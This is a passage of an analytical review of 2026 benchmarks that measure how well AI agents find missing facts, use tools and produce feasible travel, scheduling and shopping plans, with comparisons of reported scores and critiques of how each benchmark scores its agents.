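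The value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. Once the agent knows all the other hidden facts, the regret for vehicle 1's return falls to 0.007. For the 25-minute limit, the regret is zero if the agent knows only the records, but 0.141 if it knows everything else. Vehicle 2's return time has a regret of zero in both cases, because the same plan is best with or without it. The benchmark contains 95 such facts, which Tang and colleagues call twins. Each has the same form as a fact that matters and sounds just as important. An agent that asks about everything will learn both kinds equally often.

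A fact can also change the outcome without changing the decision. In a task about blending candy, an agent that didn't know today's price of glucose syrup would expect a profit of $3,250 instead of the true $2,800. But the best blend is the same at either price, so the regret is zero. The same was true of the opening hours in the example with two museums. Unlike Howard's calculation, minimax regret uses no probabilities, so a very unlikely breakdown can count for as much as a likely one.

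### What the models did with and without the facts

All four models had far more trouble finding the facts than using them. When they had to ask for the facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts.

| Model | Infeasible first plans when asking | Loss when asking | Loss with all facts | Questions per task | Loss after revisions |
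|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 8.2 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 3.9 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.62 |

On Ask2Decide, supplying the facts removed between 69% and 95% of each model's loss. On TravelPlanner in 2024, doing so removed only about 4% of GPT-4-Turbo's failures. Planning was easy for the solver on the smaller Ask2Decide tasks, where every model's loss was almost zero with all the facts. On the 17 tasks in the main group of larger problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still had a loss of 0.59 with all the facts, so modelling and solving were also a serious obstacle there.

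The agents showed only a weak preference for facts that matter. Before its first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol had learned 52% of the facts that could change the best plan and 41% of the twins. The figures were 39% and 32% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 43% and 38% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The preference disappeared on the larger problems. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these, more than on any group of smaller problems, but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

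This comparison may be a little unfair to the agents. An agent that asks about vehicle 2 doesn't yet know that the answer will be 10:40. A much earlier return time might have changed the best plan, which would have made the question a good one. The regret usually compares only the recorded value with the true value, so a question's score depends on its answer. An agent can still use the records to choose its questions, for example by checking which vehicle has the least time to spare, but even an ideal agent would sometimes ask about a twin.

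Rejections helped every model. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after up to two revisions. The other three models started far apart and finished with nearly the same loss. A rejection shows that something is wrong with the plan and often which part, so an agent can recover without having asked good questions. Tang and colleagues therefore use the first plan to measure how well a model asks questions. The revisions worked well on small tasks, but on the main group of larger tasks, every model still had a loss of at least 0.77.

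Operators differ in how much they reveal when they reject a plan. In 79 sessions with 19 people playing the operator, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it. When an ordinary language model played the operator, only 7% did. Tang and colleagues therefore built a simulated operator that samples its behaviour from the human sessions, and it left the fact out 48% of the time. In a separate check, about 1% of its answers were wrong or invented. A script that asked it about every hidden fact in turn found the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks, so an agent could get the information by asking the right questions.

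The gap also appeared with real people but was smaller. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was infeasible in 32.9% of the human sessions, compared with 6.3% when people gave it all the facts at the start. Those sessions covered only 22 of the smaller tasks, while the model's 81% in the main experiment comes from a set that includes 19 larger ones.

### What this says about search tools

The high failure rates in Ask2Decide partly reflect how Tang and colleagues chose the hidden facts. They checked that the plans that looked best without these facts were no longer best once the facts were known, because otherwise an agent could do well without asking. That makes sense for a test of asking, but it means the 58–98% range can't be used to estimate how often a missing fact ruins a plan in ordinary work.

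The ban on general questions makes the tasks even harder. A real dispatcher who was asked "is anything different today?" would probably mention the broken van. The simulated operator is more like a search tool, which needs specific arguments and gives no warnings unless asked. But a hotel search returns every hotel in a city, while the operator asks the agent to be more specific if a question covers more than three objects. An agent with search tools can often find many facts with one broad query, which is a considerable advantage on a large problem.

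A more important difference is that the agent in Ask2Decide often can't see that anything is missing. An agent planning the Vienna trip starts without a hotel price, knows that it needs one and has a tool called hotel search. In the dial-a-ride task, the records already give a return time for vehicle 1, and it looks normal. Almost half of the hidden facts change a number that the agent already has, so the agent must suspect the records before it can ask about one of these facts. This is more like a hotel search that returns last month's price without an error message than a search the agent forgot to make.

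GPT-6.1 Sol used a solver, Gurobi, when it lost 0.03 with all the facts. The model had to describe the problem correctly, but it didn't have to compare thousands of combinations itself. GPT-4-Turbo had no solver on TravelPlanner. Tang and colleagues didn't run their models without a solver, so their results don't show how well GPT-6.1 Sol would plan a trip on its own.

TravelPlanner is closer to the situation of an agent with search tools, since the agent has to query databases for the facts. Its weakness is that the 2024 models planned too badly for supplying the facts to help much. It also can't distinguish a search the agent never made from a result the agent found but didn't record.

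### Has the main bottleneck moved?

For agents that can pass the problem to a solver, the main cause of failure has shifted from poor planning to missing facts. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo failed on more than 95% of trips even when it had the facts. In 2026, the best model with a solver made nearly optimal plans once it had the facts, and it failed mostly because it hadn't asked for them. But the models, the solver and the source of the facts all changed between the two experiments, so better models alone may not explain the improvement.

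For agents that search databases and write the plan themselves, the evidence suggests that poor planning causes more of the failure than missing facts. *TREK* (July 2026), a travel benchmark, found no invented information in 94.9% of GPT-5.6's results. In 2024, on a different benchmark, about two thirds of GPT-4-Turbo's plans contained invented information. Yet only 46.2% of GPT-5.6's plans were fully feasible, mainly because just 50.7% met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs.

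*LiveGeo* (2026) found a similar pattern in November. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.7 Flash were consistent in judging whether a trip was possible 97.1% of the time, but on most checks of the route itself they passed only about 19–21% of the time. These scores don't prove that planning is to blame, because a plan can miss a traveller's need either when the agent never searched for a suitable hotel or when it found one and chose another. Running the same models on the same trips with the facts supplied would show how often each happens.

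## How often do current agents deliver a fully correct plan when they must find the facts?

In 2026 benchmarks, the best agents deliver a fully correct plan on about a fifth to two thirds of the tasks. The range is wide because the benchmarks differ in how hard the facts are to find, how many constraints a plan must satisfy and how strictly they score it. Scores on a single benchmark also rose a good deal within a few months.

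### DeepPlanning in January 2026

DeepPlanning has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. On a travel task, the agent has nine tools for searching trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and a database with an average of 7,708 records from Chinese travel and map services. It must write an itinerary of two to seven days, planned to the minute, with itemised costs. In a sample plan for three people going from Hefei to Nanjing, the agent allows 30 minutes to get out of the station, 12 minutes to drive to the hotel and, on the second morning, 23 minutes to wait for a museum to open.

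The shopping tasks have 15 tools and smaller databases, with an average of 171 records. The agent fills a basket with products that match the user's descriptions, size, delivery date and budget, and chooses which coupons to apply. Choosing a more expensive product can make the basket cheaper overall by raising the total enough for a coupon to apply.

Zhang and colleagues built each task backwards from its solution. They began with a route and a date, or a set of products. They added the user's requests, then conditions that the agent can discover only by searching, such as an attraction that is closed that day or a flight with too few seats. They then adjusted the database until exactly one best solution remained. A language model turned the conditions into a conversational request, and human experts checked the wording and confirmed that a solution existed.

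Another language model, Qwen-Plus, converts the written itinerary into a fixed format, and code then scores it. The code runs 21 commonsense checks across eight categories and tests each of the user's requests. A basket counts as fully correct only if its products exactly match those in the reference solution.

Each model could make up to 400 tool calls per task, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the results over four runs. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting did best, getting 35.0% of travel plans fully correct and 54.2% of baskets correct. It made about 224 tool calls per trip. Claude Opus 4.5 came second, getting 22.7% of travel plans fully correct with about 73 calls per trip. Of the 25 model settings compared, 13 scored below 1% on travel.

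Reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it acts, greatly improved the strongest models' results. With reasoning off, 0.4% of GPT-5.2's travel plans and 6.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's were fully correct. Reasoning also reduced Claude's tool calls from 79.5 to 72.9 per trip, so its better plans didn't come from more searching. DeepSeek V3.2 improved only from 0.0% to 0.7% with reasoning on.

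Models that made more tool calls generally scored higher. This doesn't show that extra calls would help a given model, because better planners may also check more often. Zhang and colleagues also split the results of three models by trip length, and the composite scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven. Longer trips require more facts and have more interacting constraints, so either could explain the decline.

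### Scores since January

Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting now leads the official leaderboard, which Zhang and colleagues updated in March 2026. Its travel plans were fully correct 61.5% of the time, compared with 35.0% for GPT-5.2. Its composite score was slightly lower than GPT-5.2's, at 83.2% compared with 85.8%.

The two results are compatible because when several failures fall in the same plan, more of the other plans are fully correct. Let c be the average share of the eight commonsense categories that a plan passes, and let r be the share of plans that meet all of the user's requests. If failures were independent and all eight categories were equally hard, the share of fully correct plans would be c⁸ × r. If failures were independent but some categories were harder than others, the share would be smaller.

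The table applies this formula to six agents. The last two come from *HyperMCTS* (2026), which ran newer models in an ordinary ReAct loop on the benchmark in September.

| Agent | c | r | Fully correct if failures were independent | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum setting | 86.1% | 80.3% | 24% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 88.5% | 83.3% | 31% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus, reasoning off | 83.6% | 79.9% | 19% | 26.3% |
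| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning on | 79.3% | 70.9% | 11% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.9% | 64.2% | 7% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.2% | 71.3% | 9% | 10.4% |

GPT-5.2's failures were spread across its plans almost as widely as independent failures would be, so most of its plans had at least one fault. Claude Opus 4.6 failed about as many checks, but in far fewer plans. Of the plans that met all of the user's requests, 77% of Opus 4.6's also passed every commonsense check, compared with 42% of GPT-5.2's. A traveller who looked only at the composite scores would therefore choose the wrong agent. One possible reason for this clustering of Opus 4.6's failures is that some of its runs ended without a usable plan, which would fail many checks at once, while most of its other plans were faultless.

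Small score differences on this benchmark mean little. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) ran two small Qwen models on DeepPlanning's travel tasks many times and treated a gap between two four-run averages as real only if it exceeded 3.5 points. Scores for the same agent drifted by up to five points between nights. By the 3.5-point standard, Opus 4.6's lead is real, but Qwen-3.5-Plus scored about the same with reasoning off (26.3%) as with it on (25.0%). The large gains from reasoning seen in January therefore don't carry over to every newer model.

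In October, *HGM-Dual* raised an agent's score on the travel tasks from 25.0% to 64.38% by having a program repeatedly rewrite the agent's prompts, tools and workflow. Half of the 120 evaluation tasks had also guided the rewriting, so the agent might do worse on unfamiliar trips. The 61.5% score on the official leaderboard dates from the spring of 2026 and is not the limit of what current agents can do, because the leaderboard has no model as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol.

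### Facts on web pages and in social media posts

DeepPlanning's tools return tidy records, whereas a traveller usually reads web pages. *WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang, Que and colleagues, 2026) includes more than 2,000 pages modelled on booking sites and travel guides. In one version of the test, the agent's tools return screenshots of these pages. The agent must see which entry times are sold out and combine facts from several pages, such as a museum's opening hours and how long visitors queue for security. The 150 tasks cover five European cities, and each task has at least ten constraints.

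Most of the difficulty is in the timetable. If activity j follows activity i, the plan must satisfy

s_j ≥ f_i + τ_ij + δ_j

where s_j is the time at which j starts, f_i is the time at which i ends, τ_ij is the travel time between them and δ_j is how early the traveller has to arrive. Suppose a museum visit in Vienna ends at 12:30, the next museum is 20 minutes away, and visitors must be there 15 minutes before their entry time. The second visit can't start before 13:05. If the next free entry time is 14:00, everything after it moves back by almost an hour, and the traveller may miss the last entry to a third museum. Up to five activities in a task have fixed entry times like this.

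In February, GPT-5.2 produced a feasible plan for 32.67% of the tasks when the tools returned text and for 19.33% when they returned screenshots. GPT-5.1 managed 16.67% with text and 2.67% with screenshots. A feasible plan satisfies all the timing constraints but may still have the wrong total price or the wrong hotel, so the rates for fully correct plans would be lower. GPT-5.2's feasible plans with text tools satisfied 85.34% of the non-timing constraints on average.

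Feasibility also fell steeply as the number of timing constraints rose. Averaged over the models, 36.3% of plans were feasible on tasks with six or seven constraints, 18.3% on tasks with eight or nine, and 3.4% on tasks with ten or eleven. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe this as a capacity limit at about ten constraints. GPT-5.2 still produced feasible plans for 13.5% of the tasks with ten or eleven, so the limit varies by model and may well be higher for stronger ones.

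*LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the facts harder to find by scattering them through social media. The benchmark covers about 10 km² of a city, with more than 3,600 places and about 200,000 posts and comments from RedNote, a Chinese social network. In one example, a user is driving from the office to meet a friend and wants to stop somewhere to play with short-legged dogs and then watch the sunset at a popular spot by a lake. No map lists these attributes, so the agent must find them in posts that may be vague, repetitive or irrelevant. It can make up to 30 tool calls.

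The 667 tasks range from single look-ups to plans with several unstated constraints. Ten models passed an average of 89.4% of the simplest tasks and 40.2% of the most complex ones. The 40.2% overstates how well they planned, because the most complex tasks include questions about individual places as well as requests to design a trip. The models passed an average of 75% of the questions but only 17% of the trip requests. GPT-5.4 did best on trip design, passing 10 of 35.

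Dong and colleagues attribute the agents' failures mainly to incomplete searching, imprecise queries and not combining constraints. The agents rarely distorted what they read. Most of their failed tool calls were correctly formatted but too broad or too narrow, so they returned a truncated list or nothing. One agent kept searching with the wrong tag until it ran out of calls. Another found what it needed but chose the shortest route between several shops without considering their different closing times.

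The measure used to show that agents search incompletely is ambiguous. Dong and colleagues report an "information grounding" score of 64.6% on the most complex tasks, which they interpret as the share of the necessary evidence that agents found. But their formula divides by the number of items the agent retrieved, not the number it needed. An agent that found everything it needed but also read many irrelevant posts would get a low score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are better evidence of incomplete searching. It often stopped searching early and passed only 14.3% of the complex trip-design tasks, although it passed all of the simplest routing tasks.

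### Real requests and unstated needs

The requests in all three benchmarks are synthetic. *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, the paper that introduced TravelBench in December 2025, instead collected requests and preferences from real users, who wanted to find places, plan routes and compare options as well as get whole itineraries. TravelBench has 500 requests that the agent can handle on its own, 500 where it must ask the user for missing information, and 100 that it can't fulfil.

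Real requests are harder to score because no one has built a database around them with a known solution, and two users who write the same sentence may want different things. According to *TREK*, TravelBench uses a language model and a rubric to grade the quality of conversations. That score can indicate whether an agent is helpful, but it can't be compared with DeepPlanning's 61.5%, which is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint.

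TREK uses a synthetic database and scores plans by fixed rules. Each of its 533 solvable tasks comes with a plan that gets full marks under those rules. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 had the best score on these tasks, 46.2%. Kimi-K2.5 came second with 17.1%, and the median of the 15 agents was 6.6%. The comparison included no Claude models.

GPT-5.6 failed mainly to meet travellers' unstated needs. For example, a TREK request may mention that the travellers are elderly, and a table then specifies which facilities would suit them. GPT-5.6 failed this check on 53.7% of the tasks where it applied. Its next most frequent failure, leaving too little time to travel between two places on the same day, affected 13.3%. Some of the 53.7% may come from reasonable disagreement with the table about what elderly people or families need. TREK also limits agents to 15 counted tool calls, which may be too few to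 look for a hotel with the right facilities in every city. GPT-5.2 averaged 224 calls on DeepPlanning.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Synthetic requests could make a benchmark too hard or too easy. DeepPlanning deliberately adds constraints, and few travellers have so many at once. But Dong and colleagues point out that synthetic requests may state the user's goals more completely than real ones do. An agent that scores 60% on such requests could do better with travellers who have fewer requirements and worse with those who forget to mention one, such as wheelchair access.

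The worry about a single accepted answer applies mostly to shopping. DeepPlanning accepts any travel itinerary that passes its checks, but a shopping basket must match the reference exactly, so an error in the reference means a correct basket is marked wrong. In March, Zhang and colleagues revised several shopping tasks and corrected some of the reference answers. GPT-5.2's shopping score rose from 54.2% to 61.4%, and DeepSeek V3.2's, with reasoning off, rose from 10.6% to 38.0%. Both models' travel scores stayed the same. January's shopping scores are therefore unreliable and shouldn't be compared with March's.

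Language models do some of the scoring, which adds another source of error. If Qwen-Plus gets a departure time wrong while converting an itinerary, the code may reject a good plan or accept a bad one. These errors are probably rare, because converting text is much easier than planning a trip, but the travel results don't include an error rate for this step. LifePlanner relies on language models more heavily, using three of them to judge whether a plan meets the constraints that rules can't capture. Dong and colleagues chose the three by comparing candidates with human scores on 100 cases where earlier judges had disagreed most. TREK avoids both problems by having agents submit a structured plan that fixed rules can check.

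DeepPlanning has no human baseline, so a score of 61.5% could mean that the agent plans badly or that the tasks are very hard. Its experts confirmed that every task has a solution, but did not measure how often a person with the same tools would find it. On a sample of 30 WorldTravel tasks, five people with graduate-level education produced feasible plans 77.86% of the time, more than twice GPT-5.2's rate on the full set. The sample is small, but it suggests that 100% is too high a standard for tightly packed trips, and that the models of early 2026 were still well below what careful people can do.

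### Why one benchmark blames planning and another blames missing facts

Zhang and colleagues annotated 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping, and attributed the errors to three broad causes:

- **Getting the facts.** The agent never looked up the travel time between two places, gave a tool the wrong arguments, or found a price of ¥100 and wrote ¥150 in the plan.
- **Single decisions.** The agent ignored a stated wish, such as a three-star hotel, or a condition it could have discovered, such as a flight with two seats left for four people.
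- **The plan as a whole.** The parts didn't fit together. Activities overlapped, or the basket missed the cheapest combination of products and coupons.

The most common failures were of the plan as a whole, with 101 in the travel runs and 52 in the shopping runs, compared with 86 and 21 violations of discoverable conditions. In Ask2Decide, by contrast, supplying the missing facts removed most of each model's loss, which suggests that the missing facts were the main problem.

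Part of the disagreement comes from the method. The annotators found 101 failures of one kind in 80 travel runs, so they were counting errors, and a run could have several. They also recorded where a plan broke but not what would have fixed it. If an agent never checks how long a drive takes, it may schedule activities that overlap, which looks like bad planning even though one more search could have prevented it. The category is also broad enough to include repeating the same type of restaurant over several days, which has little to do with optimisation.

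In a more direct test, WorldTravel gave five models all the facts that determine whether a timetable works, using the 30 tasks with the most fixed entry times. The models produced 27 feasible plans out of 150 when they had to find these facts and 26 when they were given them. GPT-5.2 produced 11 in each condition. For trips this tightly scheduled, the DeepPlanning annotators' view seems right, and better searching alone would have fixed almost none of the failed plans.

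The agents in Ask2Decide could use a solver, but plausible, outdated records often hid the facts the agents were missing. An agent on DeepPlanning can usually see which facts it lacks and look them up, but it must then combine everything into a plan without a solver.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. Tang and colleagues selected hidden facts that would change the best plan, and Zhang and colleagues similarly gave each task only one best solution, which makes planning mistakes count more heavily. Their annotations therefore don't show how often planning would fail in ordinary use. On a simple trip like the one to Vienna, the greater danger is a wrong fact that looks right, but a trip with five timed entries would be hard to plan even with correct facts.

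## Does better tool use lead to better plans?

Better tool use improves plans when it means looking up the right facts, keeping track of them and using them. Avoiding malformed calls also matters, but an agent that makes very few can still fail nearly every task. The evidence comes from benchmarks that score an agent's tool calls separately from its result. Most of these ask for a fact or a completed task, and few ask for an itinerary, so they test how well an agent finds information more than how well it weighs constraints.

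### A shop where the agent must find its own tools

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues ran ten models on PlanBench-XL, their benchmark of 327 retail tasks. Each task gives the agent some information and asks for something that no single tool can provide. In a simplified example, the agent has a customer's user ID and needs the status of a refund. One tool turns the user ID into an order ID, another turns that into a return number, and a third turns that into the refund status. The real tasks need at least five calls, and the agent has to work out the steps in between.

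Only 185 of the benchmark's 1,665 tools work properly. Each working tool has five unreliable variants, whose descriptions admit that they are, for example, out of date. It also has three replacements that appear only when the researchers deliberately block the original. The agent takes one action per turn, for up to 100 turns:

1. It can search for tools by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both.
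2. It can call any tool that an earlier search returned.
3. It can give its final answer.

An answer counts only if the agent reached it through valid calls, so a lucky guess fails.

A program lists every valid route through each task, so each call can be judged separately. A call counts as progress if it returns a new value that at least one valid route needs. In the refund example, fetching the order ID is progress, but fetching the customer's phone number isn't, unless another valid route needs it.

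### What the successful models did differently

The table shows the results when no tools were blocked. "Relevant results" is the share of information types an agent obtained that lie on a valid route. "Breadth" is the average number of new information types it found.

| Model | Correct answers | Invalid calls | Relevant results | Breadth | Searches per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77.1% | 0.7% | 91.5% | 27.4 | 1.6 |
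| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 8.3% | 65.6% | 25.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 52.2% | 2.9% | 85.3% | 25.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 6.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 21.5% | 59.7% | 19.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3.1% | 51.7% | 71.3% | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 10.1% | 62.4% | 18.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9% | 3.9% | 47.8% | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 6.1% | 35.3% | 7.6 | 0.2 |
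| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 9.9 | 1.5 |

Across the ten models, accuracy correlated with breadth (0.90), with the relevance of the results (0.78), and with how often an agent searched backward from the information it needed to the tools that could produce it (0.80). The correlation with the share of invalid calls was weaker (−0.44).

Making valid tool calls is not enough to complete a task. Only 3.9% of Qwen3-14B's calls were invalid, but it answered just 0.9% of the tasks correctly, compared with 77.1% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Qwen3-14B made about eleven calls for every search, so it mostly worked with the few tools it had already found. When it did search, it was about 14 times as likely to look for a tool that could use the information it had as for one that could provide what it needed. An agent that searches this way can always find a next step, but it has little way to tell whether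 that step leads to its goal.

The invalid-call rate couldn't reveal this problem because it covers only errors of form and procedure, so a well-formed request for a useless fact counts as valid. A call is invalid if the software can't read it, it has the wrong argument names, the agent hasn't found the tool yet, or the agent lacks the information the tool requires.

### How much ten models can show

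With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. The −0.44 for invalid calls falls well short (p ≈ 0.2), and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.84 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with a strong effect or none. The other three correlations are significant, but their intervals are also wide (about 0.63 to 0.98 for breadth and 0.30 to 0.95 for relevance), and their order could easily change with other models. The real uncertainty is larger still because nine of the ten models come from just four families.

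Making few invalid calls looks more like a minimum requirement for success than something that steadily raises scores, so a correlation is a poor summary of its effect. All four models that answered more than half the tasks had invalid-call rates below 9%, and the four with rates above 10% all scored below 20%. The other two, both small Qwen models, made few invalid calls and still failed. An agent that gets half its calls wrong, as GPT-5.4-Mini did, will probably fail, but going from 6% invalid calls to 1% may change little.

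General capability could explain much of the rest. A stronger model is likely to search more widely, choose better tools and reason better about what it finds, so the correlations don't show that broader searching would help a weak model. Breadth also partly measures success, because it includes information returned by the agent's successful calls, and an agent that gets further along a route will collect more of it. Relevance has a different weakness, because an agent can obtain only relevant facts and stop too early. GPT-5.4-Mini had a higher relevance score than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but answered 3% of the tasks, compared with DeepSeek's 63%.

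The same caution applies to travel planning. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of planning for several people, reports a correlation of about 0.85 between the number of tool calls and the value of the plan to the group, and concludes that tool use drives plan quality. But its eight models fall into two types, one making more than 20 calls per task and the other fewer than ten, and any other difference between the types could produce the same correlation. The link between calls and scores on DeepPlanning is open to the same doubt.

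### Where the runs go wrong

Liu and colleagues also analysed the failed runs of GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B. Most failures came after the agent had made some progress. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's, the agent made at least one progress call, then a call that brought it no closer, and never made progress again. Across the four models, the agent got back on a valid route but still fell short in only 3.0% of failures.

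The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent took a wrong turn, recovered and answered correctly. We therefore cannot conclude from the 3.0% that agents hardly ever recover.

In 78.0% of cases where an agent in a failed run made a call that brought no progress, it had already found a tool that would have helped, so another search was usually unnecessary. Agents tended to use recently retrieved tools, which received 74.1% of the unproductive calls. In 44.7% of cases, a useful tool was more than two searches old. Forgetting can't fully explain the errors, though, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool appeared again in recent results after the agent had gone wrong.

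The same figure for successful runs would be a useful comparison. After a dozen searches, almost any agent will have found something useful, so some of the 78% may reflect how many tools the agents had collected. Still, the figure rules out the simplest explanation for most of these calls, that the agent had nothing better to use.

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its failed runs, although it had been told that every task had a solution. Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong value in 81.7% of its failed runs, and Gemini-3.5-Flash searched without reaching an answer in 90.8% of its own. A wrong value is worse than no answer because the user may act on it.

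### Holding the model fixed

Testing the same model on different tasks can rule out general capability as the cause. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 185 tasks that each needed one search and one call. It solved 86% of them and made no invalid calls, but it solved none of the 327 longer tasks. If a longer task were just a series of such steps with independent errors, the model would have solved about 47% of five-step tasks (0.86⁵) and 26% of nine-step ones. Qwen3-8B seems to have lacked the ability to work out intermediate goals, which one-step tasks don't require because the request specifies both what the agent has and what it needs.

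*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) varies the wording of the request instead. It has 1,228 tools and 5,670 queries in areas such as travel, finance and music. Many queries come in a simple and a hard version that require the same tools. The simple version might ask for hotels sorted by review score, while the hard version asks for hotels "with good record". The table shows how scores changed from the simple to the hard version for queries whose tool calls didn't depend on one another.

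| Model | Exactly the right tools | Correct arguments | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4 | 84.6% → 44.5% | 83.9% → 79.4% | 90.5% → 51.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 85.1% → 44.2% | 83.5% → 78.5% | 91.1% → 49.8% |
| GPT5-mini | 81.7% → 15.5% | 81.9% → 62.6% | 83.4% → 38.0% |
| Claude-3.7 | 67.6% → 13.5% | 70.6% → 60.3% | 71.4% → 24.6% |

Claude-4's argument score fell by less than five points, while its tool and answer scores each fell by about 40. The argument score probably covers only the required tools that the model called, since on hard queries it is higher than the share of required tools called. It therefore gives little information about the tools the model left out.

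Vague wording could also make the final answer harder to write, whatever tools the model used. Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the hard queries and changing only how Claude-4 found its tools. When a retriever selected tools once, at the start, Claude-4 chose exactly the right set 3.1% of the time and answered 13.9% of the queries correctly. When it could retrieve tools again before each step, these figures rose to 47.2% and 43.8%. The argument score rose only from 66.8% to 73.6%. These results are good evidence that finding the right tools improves the answer.

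A model doesn't always need the exact set of expected tools to answer correctly. GPT5-mini answered 38.0% of the hard queries correctly but chose exactly the expected tools for only 15.5%. A model can make a harmless extra call, reach the answer another way or already know a fact. A benchmark that required the expected sequence of calls would mark some good work as wrong.

### Do specialised tools help?

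A more direct way to improve tool use might be to give agents better tools. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 621 questions and 77 tools for medicine, finance, maps, video and the web. Each question combines several conditions, and the researchers rewrote questions until an agent with only web search failed to answer them, which should favour specialised tools.

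Specialised tools made almost no difference overall. GPT-5 answered 38.2% of the questions with web search and 38.6% with specialised tools, and GLM-4.5 went from 20.6% to 21.5%. GPT-5's score changed more within individual subjects. It gained 10 points on video and 7.4 on maps, where the tools return data that is hard to find on web pages, but lost 9.7 on medicine and 9 on finance. Each subject has only about 80 to 135 questions, so a change of ten points is roughly ten questions.

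Du and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is how agents use tools rather than which tools they have. The comparison only partly supports this, because in each single-subject test the specialised tools replaced general web search. GPT-5 may have done worse on medicine because it could no longer search the web, not because it used the medical tools badly. On the 103 questions that span several subjects, agents had all the tools, and both models still scored about two points lower than with web search alone, a difference of only about two questions.

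The record of individual calls is more convincing. Du and colleagues sorted calls into those that misused a tool, those that went to the wrong tool, those that worked but returned nothing helpful, and those that returned something useful. Most results contributed little to the answer, even when the call succeeded. GLM-4.5's accuracy improved with more calls only up to about eight, then levelled off or fell.

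Agents also had trouble combining what they found. GPT-5 with web search passed 67.5% of the checks on parts of the questions but answered only 38.2% of the questions correctly. For o4-mini, the figures were 61.7% and 24.2%, about six and 14 points lower.

### Does a better plan survive execution?

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the plan, whereas the studies above start from the tool calls and look at the result. Its 4,209 cases ask a model to write either a complete plan, with every tool call and the reason for it, or only the next one to three actions, given the results so far. The benchmark doesn't run the plans. A language model judges whether each one would work and labels its errors.

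GPT-5 wrote a correct complete plan in 74.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 19.5%. GPT-4o misunderstood a tool in 15.2% of its plans, but it broke a constraint in 43.7% and made a logical error in 36.4%. When GPT-4o had to choose only the next few actions, it was right 57.6% of the time. GPT-5 did about equally well on both kinds of task, so models don't necessarily do much worse on complete plans.

Irrelevant tools also hurt complete plans more than next actions. Adding between two and ten of them lowered GPT-5's share of correct complete plans from 77.3% to 55.4%, and its score for next actions from 85.3% to 78.7%. A complete plan offers more chances to pick a wrong tool, and the model gets no results along the way that might expose the mistake.

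Sun and colleagues then checked whether better plans led to better outcomes. Three models wrote plans for 200 tasks on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and revised them after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. The share of correct plans rose by 30 to 41 points. The average reward for carrying out the plans, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. On ToolSandbox, another set of 200 tasks, plan correctness rose by 11 to 23 points and the execution score by 3 to 6.

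The gains are small partly because an agent can succeed with a faulty plan. GPT-4o's original plans on τ²-bench were correct 35% of the time, but carrying them out earned an average reward of 0.56, probably because the agent corrected some mistakes when it saw the results. The plan scores may also exaggerate the improvement, because the models revised their plans in response to criticism that used the benchmark's own error categories.

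Agents also often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then work through it in an ordinary ReAct loop. On three of four benchmarks, the agents completed all the checkable steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen3.6 did so for 37% of its plans with four or five steps and 1% of those with eight to ten. Some departures were surely sensible, since an agent that learns something new ought to change its plan, but the check counts them all as failures.

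Revising a plan well is difficult in itself. *PDEU-Bench* (2026) tested 15 models on plans that had to respect a user's preferences. The models respected them 77.5% of the time when carrying out a step, but only 18.8% of the time when revising a plan after a tool result. Only 7.0% of the revisions also met the benchmark's standard for plan quality. When a result ruled out a step, the models rarely replaced it without breaking a constraint the old plan had met.

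### What call scores leave out

To turn tool calls into a plan, an agent needs to choose what to look up, keep the results available and use them correctly. Most measures of tool use cover no more than one of these skills.

| Measure | A fault on the Vienna trip that it would miss |
|---|---|
| Share of invalid calls | The agent never looks up the museum's opening hours |
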